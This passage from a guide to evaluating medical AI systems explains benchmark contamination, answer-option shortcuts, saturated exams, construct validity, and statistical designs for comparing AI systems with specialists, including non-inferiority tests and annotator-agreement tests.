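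Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs that a model has already seen the test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed 12 models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The two best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9 percent. On average, the models correctly answered 88 percent of the questions they could reconstruct and 81 percent of the others.

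Memory could explain this 7-point gap, but so could difficulty, since a question with distinctive options may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity adds only a little to the scores, because the models also did well on the questions they could not reconstruct. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might recognise a question that it could not reconstruct from four short options.

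### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A candidate can also use the answer options as clues. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and had another model grade the free-text answers, average accuracy fell from 82 to 51 percent. Every model's accuracy fell by at least 24 percentage points, and the two models built for medicine fell the most, by 38 and 40 points. A veterinarian who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 49, so poor grading probably does not explain the fall.

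However, test-taking tricks account for only part of the drop. People also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise one, and the study did not test doctors on the questions without options. Some questions also make little sense without the options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, which could have many correct answers. Still, the result shows that an overseer should not expect these models to be 82 percent accurate when a nurse types in her own question.

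In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them, and six models answered both versions of those 68. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions. That standard is too strict, because choosing "none" requires confidence that every other option is wrong, which a capable doctor might also find harder. But this added difficulty is unlikely to explain why Llama lost nearly half its correct answers.

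For image-based systems like the hospital's scan reader, removing the image is a more informative test. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* benchmark that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66 percent right with the images and 38 percent without them, compared with 20 percent expected from random guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20 percent, so it had probably been relying on familiar sets of options. With the images, the same change raised its accuracy to 91 percent, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

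Gu and colleagues also swapped the image in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83 to 52 percent. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, but a hospital would still worry about a system that gives the same diagnosis when shown a different scan.

Other alterations affect scores less. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2025) randomly shuffled the options on a physics exam for radiotherapy specialists, and all five models still averaged above 80 percent. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* (2025) found inconsistent answers when questions departed from the usual multiple-choice format, particularly from smaller models. Newer models have since replaced those tested in these 2025 studies, and in Bedi and colleagues' study the scores of models trained to reason fell the least, so an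 assessor has to repeat the tests on the system under consideration. The 2026 experiment without options suggests that the problem persists, although it did not test Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

### Exams that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exam. They scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent, with no significant difference between any two. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on MedQA in October, and the best scored 96.9 percent.

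At that level, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, all 12 models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, but on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of the 107. No doctors checked these judgments, and models trained on similar text can share a mistake, but a one-point lead on such a test still means little.

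Models that saturate one medical exam do not necessarily saturate other medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best of the same models scored 84 percent, compared with 90 percent for human experts. On PubMedQA, which tests whether a model can judge if a research abstract supports a conclusion, the best score was 82 percent, barely above GPT-4's 81 percent in 2023.

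### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Even a secret, difficult exam with a perfect answer key can lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A MedQA question supplies the patient's history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph, whereas a doctor has to work out which questions to ask and which tests to order. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a system can interpret written cases than that it can diagnose patients. Martínez makes a similar point about the bar exam, which does not cover the law of any particular state and uses multiple-choice questions that do not resemble a lawyer's work. Whether such exams predict how well humans practise is a separate question.

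*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how well AI benchmarks in general meet this requirement. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

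The review left out benchmarks published only by companies or in specialist journals, so the medical literature as a whole may be better or worse than these papers suggest. But since nearly half of them gave no evidence of validity, an assessor cannot rely on a benchmark's name. A benchmark with "clinical reasoning" in its title may test reasoning, recall of textbook facts, or skill at eliminating options.

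### General models against dedicated medical tools

A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* shows how these weaknesses affect a practical choice. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. They used 500 MedQA questions and 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores answers for agreement with expert clinicians. They also collected 100 real questions from doctors and had 12 clinicians rate the answers without knowing which system had written them.

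| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The clinicians also preferred the general models' answers to the doctors' questions, and rated the dedicated tools about level with Google's automatic search summaries.

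The MedQA column is the least persuasive part of this evidence. Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, and general models may have seen the questions in training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers raised this problem and that the researchers added the doctors' real questions in response. Those questions are better evidence because the models were less likely to have seen them, though the clinicians may have rewarded fluent writing as well as sound medicine.

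OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The study's senior author stood by the work. A later preprint reached the opposite result, but OpenEvidence helped collect its data and paid the doctors who rated the answers. Spichak also quotes researchers who note that neither kind of system has been shown to improve patients' health.

The dispute leaves open which product is better, but the study undermines the assumption that a tool built for medicine must contain more medical knowledge. In The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*, the oncologist Ido Wolf likewise concludes that buyers should judge a tool by its demonstrated performance rather than its label.

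### What exams are good for

Despite these problems, exams are a sensible place to start. They cost very little: Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $61 putting all 3,076 multiple-choice questions to 12 models. They also allow fair comparisons, because every system can answer the same questions under the same instructions. Assessors can repeat them whenever a developer releases an update. Freyer and colleagues ran 13 of their models three times each. These were decision models, which only choose among given options, and 92 to 100 percent of each model's answers were the same in all three runs.

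Exams are most useful for ruling systems out. A system that cannot choose the right treatment when the question supplies every relevant fact and lists the answer among the options is unlikely to do so on a ward. Suppose half of the systems a hospital considers are good enough for its purpose, and 95 percent of those pass a certain exam. Suppose 70 percent of the inadequate systems also pass, because the exam is easy and some of its questions were in their training data. A pass raises the probability that a system is good enough only from 50 to 58 percent, while a fail lowers it to 14 percent.

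Before rejecting a system, though, the assessor should read its wrong answers, because some may be formatting errors or refusals. In Gu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 3 percent on the questions with missing images, mostly because it declined to answer, which is what a hospital would want.

### Checks an assessor should demand

A developer who offers an exam score as evidence should also supply results on questions the system cannot have seen. The safest questions are ones that specialists wrote after the system's training ended and have kept private. The new questions may be harder than the old ones, so a group of doctors should answer both sets to check. If the doctors score 80 percent on each set while the system falls from 95 percent on the old questions to 82 percent on the new ones, the most likely explanation is that the system was familiar with the old questions. A hospital's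 archive of scans can also provide unseen test cases, provided the developer never had access to it.

The assessor should also alter some questions, for instance by removing the options, replacing the correct one, or changing a fact in the case so that a different treatment becomes right. For the lung-scan system, one version would supply the patient's notes without the scan, to see whether the system still reports a confident result. Doctors should answer the altered questions too, to show how much harder the questions have become. The assessor should then compare answers question by question, because the total stays the same if 15 answers go from right to wrong and 15 others go from wrong to right.

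The developer should also break the results down by topic and by how much harm a mistake could do. A system that answered 930 of 950 general questions correctly but only 25 of 50 on drug doses would still score 95.5 percent overall. Even if it had answered all 50 dosing questions correctly, the rule of three would show only that its error rate on such questions is probably below 6 percent.

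## Comparing the system with human specialists

The hospital has to choose between the system and its own specialists. The most direct way to inform that choice is to give both the same cases and compare their answers. An exam is less direct because it compares the system with a fixed mark.

Researchers at Stanford ran one of the first careful comparisons of this kind in the 1970s. Their program, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying hundreds of hand-written rules. Victor Yu and colleagues published the test in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment based on the same written summaries.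 The people could use any reference book and had no time limit. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten recommendations per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then evaluated the recommendations, which were in random order and a standard format. The evaluators were not told that a computer had produced some of the recommendations. They rated MYCIN's advice acceptable in 65 percent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists, 45 percent for the resident and 30 percent for the student.

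MYCIN received 52 approvals out of a possible 80, and the best specialist received 50, with all the ratings concerning the same ten patients. The study therefore shows only that MYCIN's advice on meningitis was about as acceptable as the specialists', not that it was better. The student's low score makes that conclusion more credible, because it suggests that the judges could tell good advice from bad.

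### Designing a fair comparison

The test cases should resemble those the system will be used on. For the lung-scan system, the hospital could include every patient with a small nodule over several months, including those with blurred scans and those who turned out to be healthy. MYCIN's ten difficult cases could not show how often it would recommend antibiotics to someone who did not need them. Peter Brodeur and colleagues came closer to everyday practice in a 2026 *Science* paper, which compared a language model with physicians on randomly selected emergency patients. The model did better, though the comparison used only 76 patients' charts, according to M3 Global Research.

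An AI system should be compared with the people who would otherwise handle the cases. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested MIRA, an AI agent that works through patients' hospital records, against two groups of doctors. One group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other combined four residents, one of them newly qualified, with a radiologist and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. No hospital staffs its wards that way, so an overseer would learn little from MIRA beating the second group's average and more from seeing each doctor's own score.

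All of these doctors worked under the same conditions as MIRA. This makes the test of reasoning fair, but it can deprive doctors of things they normally rely on. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out that the model in the emergency study worked from text alone, while clinicians also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. An overseer deciding who should handle patients also needs a comparison in which each side has whatever it would have in practice. If the system does better on identical text but does worse once the doctors can examine the patient, its better reasoning has not made up for the information it lacks.

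Graders should not know whose answer they are reading. Even with the names hidden, they may recognize the system's answer if it is four neat paragraphs long and the doctor's is six words, so someone should first put the answers into a common format, as the Stanford team did. The assessor can also test the blinding by asking graders to guess which answers came from the system. The blinding has failed if they guess correctly much more often than chance.

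Finally, the assessor has to choose the endpoint, the measurement that will decide the comparison, before anyone sees the results. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* shows how much can depend on this choice. The study gave 35 exam questions to clinicians, ChatGPT-4o and CapyEngine, an assistant designed for psychiatric diagnosis.

| Endpoint | ChatGPT-4o | CapyEngine | Clinicians |
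|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Correct diagnosis in top five | 100% | 57% | 83% |
| Correct diagnosis in top ten | 100% | 63% | 83% |

ChatGPT-4o did worst on the first endpoint and best on the other two, so a researcher who chose the endpoint after seeing the results could report either that AI had beaten the clinicians or that it had lost to them. The clinicians' score is the same for five and ten diagnoses, perhaps because they seldom listed more than five, whereas a language model can easily list ten. The first endpoint matters most for a patient about to start treatment, but a clinician who wants a reminder of conditions to rule out might care more about the other two.

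HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis).

### Showing that a system is not much worse

In the CapyEngine study, the difference between the assistant's 49 percent and the clinicians' 57 percent was not statistically significant. This does not show that the two are equally good, because a small study can miss even a large difference. With only 35 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from the assistant being about 32 points worse than the clinicians to 15 points better.

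A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence instead. The system passes only if the data rule out a shortfall larger than the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the lung-scan system is right on 86 percent of cases and the specialists on 88 percent, and the hospital will accept a shortfall of up to 5 points in return for faster results. If each side reads its own sample of *n* cases, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is

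(0.86 − 0.88) − 1.96 × √[(0.86 × 0.14 + 0.88 × 0.12) / *n*]

The first bracket is the observed difference. The square root is its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

With 500 cases each, the standard error is 2.1 points and the lower bound is about −6.2. The system might be more than 5 points worse than the specialists, so the claim fails. With 1,500 cases each and the same observed accuracy, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and the bound rises to about −4.4, so the claim passes.

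These results need at least about 965 cases each to pass. But if the system really is 2 points worse, chance will push the observed gap above 2 points about half the time, and a test of that size will then fail. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a hospital needs about 1,970 cases each.

A study needs far fewer scans if the system and the specialists read the same ones. Suppose both are right on 82 percent of the scans, only the system is right on 4 percent, only the specialists are right on 6 percent, and both are wrong on the other 8 percent. The system's accuracy is then 86 percent and the specialists' is 88 percent, but only the scans on which one side was right and the other wrong affect the difference. With 500 shared scans, the lower bound on that difference is about −4.8 percentage points, and the system passes.

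A system can pass and still be worse than the specialists. With 10,000 separate cases each, the interval would run from about −2.9 to −1.1, showing that the system is worse but within the margin. The overseer has agreed to accept up to 50 extra errors per 1,000 patients and should be able to say what the patients get in return. An accuracy margin also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. The hospital could avoid this by setting the margin on expected loss.

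Margins can add up over time. If a hospital accepts a system that is 4 points worse than its specialists, and later replaces it with one that is 4 points worse than the first, the new system is 8 points worse than the specialists, even though both systems passed. The hospital should therefore compare each new system directly with the specialists.

Careless grading or case selection also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Graders who mark at random will rate everyone about the same, and very easy cases have a similar effect. The assessor can guard against this by including a candidate who ought to do worse, as Yu and colleagues did with the medical student. If that candidate also comes within the margin, the test doesn't distinguish skill levels well enough to support any conclusion.

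### Testing enough specialists

The calculation above uses a single accuracy for all the specialists, but some radiologists are much better than others. If one radiologist reads 1,500 scans, the hospital learns a great deal about that radiologist and little about the rest.

Statisticians handle this with a multi-reader, multi-case design, in which many specialists each judge many cases, ideally the same ones. The uncertainty in the specialists' average comes mainly from the choice of cases and the choice of readers, and adding cases reduces only the first. Suppose radiologists' accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points. With four readers, the standard error from the choice of readers is 6/√4, or 3 points. If the system again trails by 2 points, the lower bound will be about −7.9 even with unlimited scans, so the system cannot pass with a margin of 5. With 36 readers, the standard error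 is 1 point, and the bound can approach −4 with enough scans.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 orthopaedic physicians judge the same 40 cases without reference materials. Their 1,680 judgments are good evidence of how much such doctors vary, but weaker evidence of how the doctors or the model would do on other patients, because they cover only 40 diseases with one case each. The researchers also tested four models on these 40 cases to choose one to compare with the doctors. Choosing the top scorer this way favours a model that was lucky on those cases, so an assessor should pick the model on one set of cases and test it on another.

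### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft first described in a 2025 preprint, has produced some of the largest reported performance gaps between AI and doctors. It has a language model play a panel of five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

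*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and AI systems on 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. They began each case with two or three sentences about the patient and had to request everything else from a "gatekeeper", a language model with access to the full case. If they ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper invented a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

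Another model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a score of 4 or more counted as correct. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, usually because it had been too strict.

The comparison group was 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. On average, each doctor attempted 36 of the 56 newest cases, spending about 12 minutes on each. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly to stop them from looking up the published answers.

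| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases, but the systems did at least as well on the 56 that the doctors saw. Most of the lead came from o3, a general OpenAI model, which scored nearly 59 points above the doctors with only simple instructions. The panel mainly saved money. In one case, o3 alone ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests for a hospital patient, spent $3,431, and still reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer, learned that he had, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

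The doctors in this comparison, whose results Microsoft announced under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, were working well outside their normal role. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist instead of solving the case alone in 12 minutes. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the fair comparison would be with a whole hospital team. They also note that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure false alarms. A system that always suspected a rare disease, and so would harm many patients in an ordinary clinic, would have done well on these cases.

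The peer-reviewed study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), it added the records of 325 emergency department admissions. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of the published cases and 80.3 percent of the emergency cases, compared with 36.1 percent and 46.8 percent for generalist physicians. The physicians could consult reference materials for the published cases, and their score was nearly double the 19.9 percent in the preprint, where doctors could not use them. That restriction had probably held the doctors back, although other changes between the two studies may explain part of the rise.

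The emergency records partly answer the objection that journal editors choose puzzling cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) calls the published cases highly unusual and confusing. The system led the doctors by 47 points on those cases and by 34 on the emergency cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the panel's benefits depended heavily on the underlying model and were limited for emergencies. However, patients sick enough to be admitted to hospital are not typical of those who visit a family doctor.

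A lead of 34 points is too large to blame on a few grading errors or an unlucky sample of cases. It is good evidence that the system beats generalists at diagnosing difficult cases from written information. A rural doctor with no specialist to call would have reason to consult it about a baffling patient. A large hospital can learn much less from the result because the doctors were not specialists working together, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) observes. The simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

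### Comparing finished work across occupations

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses head-to-head comparison outside medicine as well. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, engineering and nursing, in the largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed each task themselves. Other members of the same occupation then compared the professional's work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

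This design avoids the main weakness of the MAI-DxO comparison because it compares the model's work with that of people doing their own jobs. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and both companies have released stronger models since.

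Counting ties with wins slightly inflates these figures. If two equally good professionals competed and graders declared a tie 10 percent of the time, each would win or tie 55 percent of comparisons, so a score somewhat above 50 percent means equal performance. GPT-5.4's 83 percent is well above that unless ties were very common.

An overseer in a single profession can conclude less from the human-graded results in OpenAI's original paper, because only five of the 220 tasks come from each occupation. A model that won all five nursing tasks might still lose up to 45 percent of such comparisons, by the 95 percent confidence calculation behind the rule of three. The tasks also come with complete instructions, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client needs before writing anything.

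A preference score also does not reflect how bad the losing answers are. Graders in the original study classed about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which included wrong diagnoses and advice that could cause physical harm. A model could win 83 percent of comparisons and still be unacceptable if enough of the rest were catastrophic failures. An assessor who uses the GDPval design should ask graders to record serious errors separately, in both the professionals' work and the model's.

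### The dispute over whether AI already outperforms doctors

In September 2026, doctors were arguing over a *JAMA* article by the bioethicist and oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla. After reviewing hundreds of studies, they contended that AI already outperforms physicians at five core tasks. These include obtaining useful information from patients, diagnosing them, ordering tests and managing chronic disease, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). For cognitive work of this kind, they wrote, AI alone would probably provide better care than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. (Whether human review improves on the machine's answer is a separate question.)

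*Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026), an op-ed written with a co-author, restricts its forecast to "some medical tasks". Emanuel has said that the prediction is about the situation four years from now. He and his co-author expect the gap between autonomous AI and AI-assisted physicians to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skills.

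The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, replied that some of the studies the article cites were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradict its conclusions. He pointed to a February 2026 study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and requires human judgment and intuition, as eMarketer reports in *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

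Whyte's complaint about simulations applies to the evaluation of MAI-DxO, where a language model stood in for the patient and the laboratory. Simulation is a separate issue from blinding, since Yu and colleagues blinded their judges even though MYCIN treated no patients, and a trial on real patients can be unblinded. Brodeur's emergency study is harder to dismiss as a simulation because it used real patients' charts, though neither the model nor the doctors it was compared with treated those patients.

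The chatbot study is the AMA's better argument. An AI system that works without a doctor must get its information from patients, who may leave out an important symptom or not know which details matter. In Microsoft's test, the gatekeeper had the complete file and answered in clinical language. The chatbot study therefore bears directly on the article's claim that AI is already better at obtaining information from patients. It does not undermine the claim about diagnosis once the facts are available, which has much stronger evidence.

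Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The Khoslas invest in or run technology companies, and the AMA represents the doctors whose work is at stake. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA insisted, in a framework issued in August, that doctors remain central to care. eMarketer also cites a survey by the company Sermo in which 99 percent of physicians said that doctors should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey measured doctors' preferences and does not show whether doctors or the systems are more accurate.

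Part of the dispute is about which outcomes to measure. Robert Wachter, a physician, accepts that AI will learn to accurately summarise the problem in a messy real case, which many doctors had thought only humans could do. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he thinks the article neglects the many things doctors do for patients besides diagnosing them and choosing treatments. A trial could test some of these by randomly assigning similar patients to doctors or to an AI system with emergency backup, then recording whether the patients followed the treatment plan, returned when they got worse, and recovered.

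## Testing where experts disagree or no answer is known

A biopsy eventually shows whether a nodule was cancer, but many expert judgments have no such reference standard. Suppose the hospital also wants the system to choose which patients its doctors should discuss at the weekly cancer meeting. Experienced radiologists disagree about this, and no later result shows who was right. For such tasks, assessors usually ask several specialists, treat the majority's answer as correct, and count how often the system matches it.

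The resulting score is hard to interpret. If each case has a right answer that nobody can look up, and three radiologists each independently find it 80 percent of the time, their majority is right in about 90 percent of cases. Even a perfect system would therefore match the majority only about 90 percent of the time. Each of the three matches it in 84 percent of cases, partly because her own vote helps to decide it. A fourth, equally good radiologist would match it in only 74 percent. A system that matched the majority in 80 percent of cases would look worse than the panel's members, although it would be right about 88 percent of the time, compared with their 80 percent.

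Nobody knows these figures for a real panel. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that the highest achievable score differs from task to task. An assessor who doesn't know that maximum can't tell a good score from a poor one.

### Comparing the system with a member of the panel

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes holding human annotators, the people who label cases, to the same standard as the system. If the annotators are radiologists, for example, the assessor sets one aside and checks, for each patient, whether her answer or the system's is closer to the other radiologists' answers.

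Suppose that over 100 patients the system is closer 18 times, the radiologist is closer 12 times, and they tie on the other 70, so the system leads by 6 points. The assessor gives the system an allowance of 10 points because it is cheaper than another radiologist. The system wins if the data rule out that it trails her by 10 points or more. Its 6-point lead is 16 points above that limit, or nearly three standard errors, so it wins. The assessor repeats the comparison for every radiologist, with a statistical correction for multiple comparisons, and the system passes if it wins against at least half of them.

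The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 cases. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of them. Each dataset had up to 24 attempts, so some of the passes may be due to luck.

The test also requires the same people to label all the cases, which rarely happens in a hospital where radiologists work shifts. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues later collected did not meet the requirements of this test and a similar one.

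### Swapping one human judgment per case

Omar and colleagues, including all three creators of the original test, published a successor called AltRA-Test in November 2026. The test requires at least three human judgments per case, regardless of who made them. The assessor measures how well the human judgments agree, replaces one per case with the system's, and measures agreement again.

Suppose three radiologists judge each of 100 patients, and half of all their votes are for discussing the patient. They are unanimous on 60 patients and split two to one on 40. In a split panel, two of the three possible pairs of radiologists disagree, so 26.7 percent of all pairs disagree. If the same votes were distributed at random, about 50.2 percent would. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, compares the two figures:

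α = 1 − 0.267 / 0.502 ≈ 0.47

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

When the system contradicts a unanimous panel, the swap creates a split. When it sides with the majority of a split panel, the swap makes the panel unanimous only if it happens to remove the dissenter, which it does one time in three. The test permits a small loss of agreement, a non-inferiority margin that grows with the disagreement among the people:

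margin = 0.1 × (1 − α of the human panel)

Here the margin is about 0.053, so disagreement may rise by a tenth, from 40 split panels to 44.

One swap on one set of patients could give a misleading result by chance, so the assessor repeats the procedure hundreds of times. Each time, the assessor draws 100 patients at random from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The system passes if the loss stays within the margin in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. The table compares two hypothetical systems, using approximate calculations.

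| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels it contradicts | 5 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Split panels in which it joins the majority | 30 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Expected split panels after the swap | 35 | 42 |
| Alpha after the swap | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Repetitions within the margin | 99% | 67% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

System B adds two split panels on average, which is within the margin, but 100 patients are too few to rule out a larger loss. If its behaviour stayed the same, the hospital would need about 1,350 patients to show that it passes.

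Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model accepts every kind of input, which left 201 pairings of a model with a dataset. The models passed in 71 pairings (35 percent) when prompted to reason step by step. They passed in 95 (47 percent) when each model used the best of up to five prompting techniques for it, though this also gave it up to five chances to pass by luck. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 100.

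Results depended heavily on the task, so a model's pass on one task is little reason to expect a pass on another. Every model passed on one set of reviews, but none passed on the datasets about persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. People agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness data, with an alpha of 0.90, and even the best model lowered alpha to 0.61.

One image dataset had known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed the test were accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompting technique were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is encouraging, but people labelled those images correctly 94 percent of the time, and the test might work less well where people are often wrong.

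### What a pass leaves open

A pass means the system can stand in for a typical member of the panel. If the panel consists of careless students, a system can pass by being about as careless, so the overseer needs separate evidence that the panel's members are experts.

The most serious limit, which Omar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test cannot detect errors the system shares with the human experts. Suppose radiologists have all learned to disregard a certain faint shadow that deserves discussion, and the system has learned the same from their reports. Replacing their judgments with the system's would leave agreement as high as before. The test can also penalize a system for being right. System A contradicted a unanimous panel on five patients, and all five counted against it even if it was correct. The hospital could follow those five patients closely, since later events may show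 who was right.

A pass also means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement (alpha) was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

A panel's overall agreement can also hide differences between groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the test against the whole panel. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

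### Scoring consistency

An assessor can also learn something from the system's answers alone. James Shanteau and his fellow psychologist David Weiss proposed in 2003 that a good judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case on another day. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, partly named after the statistician William Cochran, divides one property by the other:

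index = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeats

Suppose three readers each rate how suspicious three nodules look, from 0 to 100, and rate them again a week later.

| | Nodule 1 | Nodule 2 | Nodule 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reader | 88, 92 | 48, 52 | 8, 12 | 400 |
| Erratic reader | 90, 50 | 70, 30 | 50, 10 | 1 |
| Backwards reader | 8, 12 | 48, 52 | 88, 92 | 400 |

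The steady reader's averages for the nodules are 90, 50 and 10, and the overall average is 50. Discrimination is the spread of these averages, 2 × (40² + 0² + 40²) / 2 = 3,200, where the first 2 is the number of ratings per nodule and the divisor is the number of nodules minus one. Each of the six ratings is 2 points from its nodule's average, so inconsistency is 6 × 2² / 3 = 8. The index is 3,200 / 8 = 400.

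If nodule 1 is the most dangerous, the backwards reader has the order exactly wrong and still scores 400. A system could make a subtler version of this mistake by consistently rating scans according to which scanner produced them. So a low score is a reason to doubt a judge, but a high score doesn't show that the judge is right.

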